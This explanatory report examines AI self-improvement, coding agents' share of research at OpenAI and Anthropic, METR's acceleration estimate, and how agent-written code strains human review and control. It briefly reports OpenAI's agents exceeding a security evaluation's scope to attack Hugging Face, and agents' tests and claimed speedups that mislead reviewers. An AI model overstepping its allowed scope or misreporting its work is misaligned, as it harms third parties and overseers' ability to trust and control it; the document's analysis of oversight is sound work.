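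Frozen weights would guarantee that progress eventually stops, but the gains before then could be uneven, because the formula doesn't determine when they come. The agent could improve by 0.01 in each of ten rounds, then write a useful tool and improve by 0.30 in the next. In one of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' examples, an agent writes and keeps a script that runs tests in isolation, which lets it check kinds of repair that it couldn't check before.

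The conclusion depends on two assumptions that nobody has proved:

- Rewriting the scaffold can widen the set of results an agent can reach while the weights stay the same.
- There is a ceiling V*(W) that applies to every scaffold the model can build.

The team had a proof-checking program verify the algebra, but they acknowledge that this can't show whether the assumptions are true of real agents.

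As stated, the assumption that there is a ceiling is almost trivial, because V can never exceed 1. Frozen weights are a meaningful limit only if V*(W) is well below 1, and there is no known way to calculate V*(W).

A scaffold can also contain other models. During the scaffold-only stage of SIA's legal task, the agent built its solution around a simple statistical classifier, which has its own learned weights. The weights of gpt-oss-120b stayed the same, but the agent gained a newly trained component. An agent with enough money and permission could train a much larger model, or pay to use one, and call it as a tool. The ceiling on what the agent could do would then depend on everything it could access, and the original weights would be a poor guide to that ceiling.

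Most agents don't have that freedom, and for them the strength of the model matters. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave two Claude models the same scaffold and 55 real software issues. Sonnet solved 85–89% of them and the smaller Haiku 44–49%. An issue counted as solved if at least 60% of its tests passed. They also cite a 2026 study by Xue and Yang in which a strong model did better when it designed its own improvement process, while a medium one did worse. Both results suggest that there is a limit to how much a scaffold can improve a weak model's performance, though neither shows where that limit is.

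Evidence that scaffolds widen an agent's reach is harder to find than it looks. MGM raised a fixed model's score from 50.8% to 93.2%, but the original agent might have solved many of the extra tasks if it had tried more often. An agent that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt has this chance of at least one success in k attempts:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has an 88% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. A new scaffold that raised the chance per attempt to 90% would look like a breakthrough on a benchmark that allows one attempt, even though the model could already usually solve the task within 20.

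Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment to separate reach from reliability. The same model would attempt the same tasks many times with each of four scaffolds: one with no tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can write tools and keep them. If the model solved tasks with the richer scaffolds that it couldn't solve in as many attempts with the simpler ones, the scaffolds would have widened the agent's reach. Equal results would count against the theory. The team has not run the experiment.

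Their existing data can't settle the question. Over three rounds of revision, Sonnet's average gain fell from 0.156 to 0.029, but tasks it had already solved couldn't improve further. In 401 recorded sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of changed code tended to shrink as the session went on. The same happened in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed, so the smaller changes may simply reflect how people and agents finish a piece of work.

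A scaffold edit can make an earlier test out of date whether or not the theory is right. The score of ELITE's agent rose almost 22 points after a single edit, with its weights frozen. A gain that large matters whether the edit let the agent do new things or made it more reliable.

Running more agents is another scaffold change that may or may not help. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues prove that picking the best of several agents' answers gives a ceiling equal to the highest ceiling among those agents. They define the ceiling as the best result on any task, so a group can still solve more tasks than any of its members. If one agent can solve only task 1 and another only task 2, the pair can solve both, although their joint ceiling is the same. This requires that the agents fail on different tasks and that someone can recognise the right answer. Without a way to check, a majority vote works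 only if fewer than half the agents fail each task. The researchers tested 30 agents built on Claude models on 55 tasks, and on 23 of those tasks at least half the agents failed.

### When code affects the next model

An agent can write a program that leaves θ and Σ unchanged at the time but affects a model that someone trains later. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms by generating and testing many versions of a program. Zhou and colleagues count this as solving a task, because the search improves the program without changing the agent.

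The same program can matter a great deal if it speeds up a calculation used in training. Suppose the calculation takes a fraction f of the training time and the new code runs it s times as fast. Training then takes

new time / old time = (1 − f) + f / s

If code that accounts for 20% of training time runs 1.25 times as fast, training takes 4% less time. The same training run would produce much the same weights a little earlier, so the model wouldn't be better. It improves only if its developer uses the saved time for more training or more experiments. The process becomes recursive if the resulting model is better at finding such savings.

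Code that produces training data has a more direct effect on what a model learns. An agent might write a program that generates maths problems with known answers, or save records of its own successful repairs. These files affect a model only if somebody trains it on them. Models also help choose data that people wrote. For the FineWeb-Edu collection, a Llama model rated web pages for educational value, and developers used its ratings to train a classifier for selecting which pages to keep. The Llama model's weights stayed the same, but its ratings influenced every model trained on the collection.

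An agent can also write the test that determines which attempts earn a reward during training. In EUREKA, a 2023 system, a language model wrote reward functions that a training program used to teach other models to act. According to *SIA*, the trained models didn't update the model that wrote the rewards.

A fault in a reward test can be harder to undo than a fault in a tool. Suppose a developer used the orchard's rainfall function to score a model's answers during training. The function leaves out days with a broken gauge, so the model would be rewarded for totals that are too low. Correcting the function later would fix the orchard's report, but the trained model would still tend to give low totals.

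### What else a weight change needs

An agent can improve its scaffold with little more than permission to edit some files and a way to check the result. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer process for improving the model itself, which includes collecting data, selecting the useful part, training on it and evaluating the outcome. An agent can write code for each step, but the code alone isn't enough.

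Training data has to contain something the model can learn from. SIA's graphics-chip task had no training examples, only a timer that scored each attempt, and most early attempts ran slowly or failed to compile. The system therefore weighted each attempt in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is its reward. With rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and β set to 0.5, the good attempt gets 79% of the weight. If all three had failed equally, they would have the same weight, and training would not favor any of them. Tasks without an automatic score are even harder, because someone has to supply examples or judge the answers.

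Training also takes computing power. SIA needed H100 chips, which are made for data centres, even though LoRA trains only a small correction. ELITE's scaffold search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which left the model unchanged, took five hours and cost about $8. But a scaffold search can also need a lot of computing power. MGM trained nothing, yet it used eight H100s for 40 hours on Polyglot and 96 hours on SWE-bench Verified.

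Developers need to test a model more broadly after training than after most scaffold edits, because new weights can change responses unrelated to the training task. *SIA* reports each trained model's score only on the task it trained for, so a model that got better at naming criminal charges could have become worse at something else without the results showing it. A developer who kept the old weights can restore them, but that also undoes the useful changes.

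Finally, the agent needs enough access to the training system to read the weights, start a training run and put the result into use. SIA could do this with gpt-oss-120b because the weights are public. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was making all the decisions, but SIA couldn't do the same to it because Anthropic keeps its weights private. An agent inside an AI company may be able to edit the training code but have no authority to start a large run or replace the model that customers use.

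## How much do coding agents contribute to building new models?

Coding agents now write most of the code at Anthropic and finish nearly half of the shorter research tasks at OpenAI without help. People at both companies still direct the research and supply most of the main ideas. It is less clear how much sooner better models arrive as a result. The best available estimate covers only Anthropic, whose models seem to be improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, probably in large part because of AI.

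### What OpenAI's agents can finish alone

OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so readers can infer little about the system's reliability from the announcement alone.

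OpenAI estimates how reliable agents are from its researchers' everyday use of them. It sorts tasks by the time a person would probably need, and an AI classifier judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome, so the published success rates are too high if agents fail at those tasks more often than at the rest. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

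OpenAI's 18 November update, which has the same main title, *Research acceleration*, estimates how often agents succeed on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

Even a low success rate can save time, because the researcher can still do the task by hand after the agent fails. Suppose a task takes a person h hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes d hours. If the agent succeeds with probability p, delegating the task costs the researcher on average

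d + (1 − p) · h

If a task takes a researcher six hours, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes half an hour, the agent saves an average of about 17 minutes per task at a 13% success rate and an hour and 36 minutes at 35%. The saving grows almost sixfold while the success rate less than triples. These figures assume the researcher notices every failure, and a missed bug in a training run could easily waste more time than the agent ever saved.

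The rates also vary widely by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from a Russian news article about the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
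| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

The figure for inference code is low, possibly because companies keep that code private and any change to it has to work with everything already there. By contrast, the whole programs that agents have built from a specification came with detailed requirements and were often similar to public projects.

### A rising rate can hide a change in the tasks

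OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to the news site Infobae. This effect could be large. If agents did only two kinds of work, and their success rates stayed at 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code, then increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the tasks would raise the overall rate from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

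There is some evidence of such a shift. OpenAI classified the text its agents produced between January and August and found notable growth in monitoring and technical help, the top two categories in the table. It also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often, which would tend to lower the success rate. Sorting tasks by length removes part of the effect of this change, but a two-hour monitoring task and a two-hour programming task still fall in the same group. Giving agents the same set of tasks every month would help show whether a higher success rate came from better agents or easier work.

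Researchers are using agents much more. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily agent use was worth more than $600 in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, it rose from more than $7,000 to $23,000. By October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. These figures don't show how much the agents contributed to the research, because eight hours spent retrying the same failed command would also count as a workday.

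OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents do about as much as 100 without them, or roughly 1.7 times as much per person. The trade was hypothetical, though, and people tend to misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

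### Who has the ideas?

OpenAI also asked researchers to say who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers who worked on pretraining credited people with every idea they named as central. AI models helped implement those ideas. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Infobae describes a change in one area, pretraining, for GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released on the same day as the November report. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a modification. Researchers in safety monitoring and in post-training, which shapes how the model responds, still credited people with every idea they named for both models.

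These are recollections from people who may give themselves too much credit, and nobody can say precisely how much of an idea belongs to whoever made it work. The difference between the two models is still interesting because it concerns high-level planning, which agents had done very little of. In the September report, such planning made up only a tiny share of the text that agents produced.

Several researchers said that agents lack "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth testing, and that the agents' output needs close checking before anyone uses it at scale. But one of these researchers had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

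In a small outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to establish a success rate, and both companies have released stronger models since. But the results match OpenAI researchers' description of agents as much better at carrying out a study than at deciding what would make it convincing.

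### Why most of the code may be a small part of the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code is only one part of research, so this increase does not show that research at Anthropic now moves several times as fast.

The same arithmetic as for training time applies here. If agents do a fraction f of the research s times as fast, then

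speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

Here f is the share of research *time* that the agents speed up, which can be very different from their share of the code.

| Share of research time that agents speed up (f) | Speed-up if that part goes 10 times as fast | Speed-up if that part takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |

Suppose researchers used to spend 20% of their time writing code, and agents now do that work ten times as fast. Agents would write 100% of the code, but the research would go only about 1.2 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't raise that above 1.25, because people would still have to choose experiments, wait for results and interpret them.

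The formula also leaves out the time spent checking the agents' code, which lowers the speed-up. But it assumes a fixed list of work, so it misses the benefit of new experiments. A researcher with 16 agents may run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, and one of them may lead to a better model.

Running more experiments requires chips as well as code. OpenAI found that the number of experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its supply of computing power had also grown. That month, OpenAI restricted where its researchers could run Astra models, and in the following week the chips assigned to one type of training for those models fell by 59.2%. Training of other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that chips were scarce and that researchers had plenty of other experiments ready to run, so faster coding alone would probably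 have done little to get those experiments run sooner.

Anthropic also publishes a measure of work beyond code. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it can complete most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks was fully autonomous, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% can't simply replace f in the formula, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, and people still spend time on the tasks it leads.

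### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The shares of code and tasks handled by coding agents describe how people work, but finding out whether models are improving faster requires measuring the models. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

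METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. On that index, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

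The estimated speed-up depends on which models and benchmarks the calculation includes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave a speed-up of 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR's estimate was higher because it added models that Anthropic had trained but not released. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

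Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. The index consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness in research with no clear right answer.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

A faster pace could have causes other than AI, such as more chips, more staff or a lucky discovery. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training doesn't explain it. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

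A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old rate. If AI is responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9 years, it added about 0.7 years of progress. That is a large effect, but far below what Anthropic's employees report about themselves. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what employees had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

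METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's productivity isn't the company's. But the two numbers don't necessarily conflict. If half of the research time goes on people's own work and half on waiting for experiments to finish, making people 12 times as fast gives

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8

The 50% is an invented figure, but it shows how a very large gain for each researcher could produce only a modest one for the company. On that assumption, a later jump from 12 to 24 would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.8 to 1.9, unless experiments also became faster or researchers needed fewer of them.

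Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, took out the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

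METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free use of them, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It also criticised its host, Anthropic, saying that the company's public risk report from August understated how much the work was accelerating. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

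*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed quickly in November across three documents. The company's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI could plausibly be the cause. In an early November version of its investor prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic doesn't consider that model to have met it, though the judgement is uncertain. A day later, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. It therefore hasn't claimed to have observed a sustained doubling from its current models, although METR's central estimate is very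 close to a doubling.

### Can anyone see it from outside?

If AI were speeding up research throughout the industry, public measurements should show some sign of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for acceleration in four metrics and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed steady progress. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before models that reason at length appeared, so it could have missed a real acceleration.

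An acceleration in three out of four measures is consistent with AI-driven research, but better training on checkable problems would produce the same pattern. Public data also lags behind what the companies have. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Claude Mythos followed two months later. Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this felt like an acceleration but it was too early to tell. METR could add several months of unreleased models to the same trend.

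OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change than Anthropic's. On OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, the models it tracks have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Even that difference may not be real, because the two rates come from different versions of the index and cover overlapping periods.

OpenAI has also published a more direct measure of pretraining. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, and its loss L is the average surprise at the tokens that actually follow:

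L = −(1/N) · Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. The test uses text that the model hasn't seen in training, so memorising a benchmark's answers doesn't help.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity scores, where lower is better, hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. They began to improve with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. This looks like an acceleration that started in 2026, though the evidence has several weaknesses. The scores don't reflect what models learn after pretraining, and that later learning produced most of the progress up to late 2025. Scores also aren't directly comparable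 between models that split text into tokens differently. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text for the test, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Even a real fall in perplexity wouldn't show whether agents, larger models or better data had caused it.

### Has a feedback loop begun?

There is now strong evidence that models help to build better models, which is a loop in a weak sense. It is harder to tell whether each new model speeds up research enough to make the next one arrive sooner, even as further improvements become more difficult to find. Frozen weights may limit how much scaffold changes can achieve, but that doesn't settle the question, because every new model has new weights.

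A simple model separates the two cases. Suppose each improvement multiplies the speed of research by m, while the next improvement of the same size takes d times as much work. If one step takes time T, the next takes

T_next = T · d / m

Suppose the first step takes 12 months and each improvement makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each step takes 1.3 times as much work as the last, the next two steps take 10.4 and 9.0 months, and progress keeps accelerating. If each step takes 1.8 times as much work, the next two take 14.4 and 17.3 months, so progress slows even though AI still helps. Without AI, the second step in the slower case would take 21.6 months.

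People who believe such a loop has started can point to METR's finding that AI's contribution at Anthropic grew over the year. METR also saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would stop progress in the next 12 months, and concluded that the risk of even faster acceleration is significant. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity.

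Mowshowitz reaches a similar view in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and notes that the change surprised people who follow the subject closely. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* reports that Anthropic's Jack Clark predicted in June that progress would get faster. Clark is not a neutral observer, but METR's estimate supports his prediction.

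The case that the loop is still too weak rests on the work agents can't yet do alone. McCandlish reads METR's report as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Employees told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assistance, with some signs that fully autonomous work will matter more soon. At OpenAI, agents still fail at most tasks of four to eight hours, and people come up with nearly all the central ideas. If agents speed up only the easier parts of research, the harder parts take up a growing share of the time. OpenAI makes this point about its own figures and expects the hardest tasks to automate, along with computing power, to become the main limits.

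METR is also not confident that it would have recognised a bottleneck, since its view of what the bottlenecks might be changed several times during the 11 weeks. A doubled pace could be the start of a rapid acceleration, or a one-time increase as agents became good enough to take over programming and monitoring. A self-sustaining loop needs m to stay above d from one model to the next. About a year of data from one company, most of it secret, is too little to estimate either number.

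Agents have probably made research at Anthropic substantially faster, and the gain grew during 2026. This claim has much better support than the forecasts of superintelligence within a year, which depend on the gain continuing to grow through kinds of work that people still mostly do. The clearest sign of this would be research that kept speeding up while the supply of chips grew no faster than before, along with agents supplying central ideas in more than one part of the work.

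## What does agent-written software change about human control?

Agents that write software make it harder for people to know what their systems do, because the amount of code is growing faster than the time people have to read it. Limits on what an agent can access still work, as long as something outside the agent enforces them. Stopping a system takes more work than it used to, because a program can keep running long after the agent that wrote it has finished.

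Control in this sense means being able to know what a system does, limit what it can do, and stop it or reverse its effects. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. The orchard's manager could delete the rainfall tool without reading its code. She could also read every line and be unable to shut the tool down if she had no password for the machine it runs on.

### People read a smaller share of the code

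In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged per person within a year. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened next, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

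Developers who took up AI early had already been more productive than their colleagues, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect of the tools. The team instead compared each developer with their own earlier record, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. The basic version of the model is

log(y_it) = α_i + β₁ · Adopted_it + β₂ · Post_t + ε_it

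Here y_it is the number of pull requests that developer i opened in month t, and α_i is that developer's usual level. Adopted is 1 in months when the developer used AI, Post is 1 after the announcement, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The effect of adoption is β₁. A stricter version controls for anything that affected all developers in a given month and for each developer's accumulated AI use. It implies about 1.46 times as many pull requests per developer by April 2026, while the raw average had risen 2.09 times.

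The company's total number of pull requests grew even more, to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewer checked rose from about 19% to 84%. The table scales the earlier volume to 100 pull requests and assumes the percentages cover the same months as the growth in volume.

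| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person wrote a comment on it | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. Much of the extra human review was thin, since most of it consisted of approvals without a comment. Meanwhile, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

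Reviewers had less time for all changes, whether or not AI wrote them. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review, and they drew about 9% more comments. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the decline in human review was deliberate.

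The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is weaker evidence about unnoticed faults, which are the kind that less review would leave behind. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so its output probably grew more than most companies' would. Two other statistical methods gave smaller and less certain estimates of the gain per developer, but the review figures are counts that don't depend on how that gain is estimated.

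Developers elsewhere say they now look for different things when they review code. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of those who answered a question about their own reviews, 71% said they now paid more attention to matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. More than half also said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem.

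Reviewing the overall design could be a good use of limited time, because tests are poor at catching a program that works as designed but was designed to do the wrong thing. But a reviewer who looked only at the design would probably miss a detail such as how the orchard's function treats missing readings.

AI reviewers don't seem to have solved the problem of volume. In the survey, developers who used AI to review code were no less likely to have trouble keeping up. The most overloaded developers may have turned to AI review first, so this result doesn't show that the tools are useless. Agents that review one another's changes, as they do at OpenAI, may also miss the same faults, just as the agents that Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested often failed on the same tasks.

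*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether anyone still understands the work. An independent auditor would pick an important contribution, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design and behaviour thoroughly, but wouldn't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network beyond what the field knows. If they failed, work on that contribution would stop until they fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything.

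Auditing a random sample takes much less effort than reading everything, and it works best when there is a lot the team doesn't understand. If a team couldn't explain 20% of its work, auditing ten random pieces would have an 89% chance of finding at least one it couldn't explain. At 2%, the chance would be only 18%. Bodkin and colleagues give evidence that human review, measured by comments per line of code, is declining in open-source AI projects, but this doesn't show how well audits would work.

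### How much of the extra code gets released?

Code that nobody has read does little harm until someone uses it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code produced with AI tools is put to use, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable because many apparent non-users may have been using AI privately.

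The table shows the combined effect of adopting successive kinds of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

| Output per developer | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. The release figure doesn't cover agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan business school, that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software directly. The 30% is roughly the compounded effect of autocomplete (10%) and agents that work alongside a developer (20%).

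Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still need human effort, such as reviewing changes. In their model, code from one stage and human effort at the next are hard to substitute for each other, with an estimated elasticity σ of 0.25. If the supply of code became unlimited, the output of the next stage could grow only by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ / (σ − 1))

where θ is the weight of the incoming code. With an invented weight of one half, that comes to 1.26. Infinite code would produce 26% more finished work.

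Such a bottleneck also gives somebody a chance to refuse. A company that automates it to go faster loses that chance unless it puts another check in its place.

The study probably misses some of the software that matters most for control. It uses public projects, so it leaves out most internal company programs. A web service can also go live without anyone recording a release on GitHub, as the orchard's rainfall server did. Demirer and colleagues couldn't measure quality directly either, but they found more new apps in several large app stores since mid-2025 without any increase in total use, so a lot of the added software may have hardly any users to harm.

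### When an agent writes both the code and its tests

A company could accept people reading less code if its tests were good enough to replace that review. But a useful test needs a separate understanding of what the program should do, and an agent that misreads a request may write tests based on the same misreading, as the orchard's agent did.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much seeing faulty code affects the tests a model then writes. They had five models write ten solutions to each of many short Python tasks. From the programs that gave wrong answers, they chose the one for each task whose fault was hardest to expose. The same model then wrote tests, either continuing the conversation in which the faulty code had appeared or starting afresh with only the task description.

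Tests written in the continued conversation caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh one, which takes very little effort to start, caught 25%. Both figures are low partly because the researchers picked difficult faults, so the comparison is more informative than either rate.

Line coverage, a common measure of test quality, would not have shown the difference. It is the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, and it averaged above 95% for every model in both arrangements. A test can run a faulty line and still expect the wrong answer from it. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) likewise reports that coverage of buggy code doesn't necessarily show whether the tests will find the bug.

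The effect also appears with real bugs. One bug in a widely used Java library made a function report that two copies of the text "abc" were different if the program stored them differently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) showed this function to a model, and it wrote a test requiring the wrong answer. They repeated the exercise with 318 functions and 11 models.

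| What the model saw | Tests that confirmed the bug | Tests that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| The buggy code | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| The buggy code and a description of its purpose | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Only the description | 2.7% | 4.5% |
| The corrected code | 0.5% | 8.5% |

The models wrote the descriptions themselves after reading the buggy code. A description helped noticeably only when the models could no longer see the code. The last row isn't an option in practice, since anyone who had the corrected code wouldn't need the test. But it shows how much the bug itself was misleading the models.

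Better models may not remove the problem. The models that wrote the most useful tests for correct code also tended to write the most tests that treated a bug as correct behavior, perhaps because they followed the faulty logic more closely. This study tested models from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

Agents' tests aren't generally worse than people's. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared agent-supported pull requests with human developers' pull requests in the same projects, and found that the new tests looked alike and covered the changed code equally well. But agents were less likely to update or delete old tests, which gradually leaves a project with tests for behaviour its developers no longer want.

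Tests can also check the wrong property. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at changes that agents claimed would make a program faster. Only 11% came with a test of speed. The researchers reran 30 changes that projects had accepted. Of these, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or slowed the program down. The accompanying tests couldn't have shown which changes improved speed. Nearly half of the 30 also changed what the program did on inputs the tests didn't cover.

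*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) points out that tests people wrote earlier record what a project's developers intended. Those tests provide the missing second view, but a new program has none. Carlini, who used to look for security holes in large companies' products, warns that when an agent works alone, it is easy to see tests pass and assume the job is done. He calls the prospect of programmers deploying software they have never personally verified "a real concern".

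### Why a list of tools stops working as a limit

Many agents ask for permission one tool at a time, but even a short list of tools only roughly describes what an agent can do. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends email may each be harmless alone, but together they can send a private file to a stranger. With ten tools, there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, and a person who has approved each tool has judged only the ten tools, not the sequences.

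The list of tools shows much less of what the agent can do once it includes a tool for running code, because that tool covers every program the agent can write and the machine will run. If the orchard's manager refused the agent a tool called delete_readings but gave it a code-running tool and a password with full access to the database, the agent could still write a program that deletes the readings. It might do this without bad intent, for example to remove readings it thought were duplicates.

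OpenAI's agents showed the need for firmer limits in July 2026, when they went beyond the scope of a security evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Limits on resources are more reliable because they don't depend on predicting what program the agent will write. The agent's code can change the orchard's database only by sending a request that the database accepts. The database checks the credential (the key or password sent with the request), and this check works the same way whatever code produced the request.

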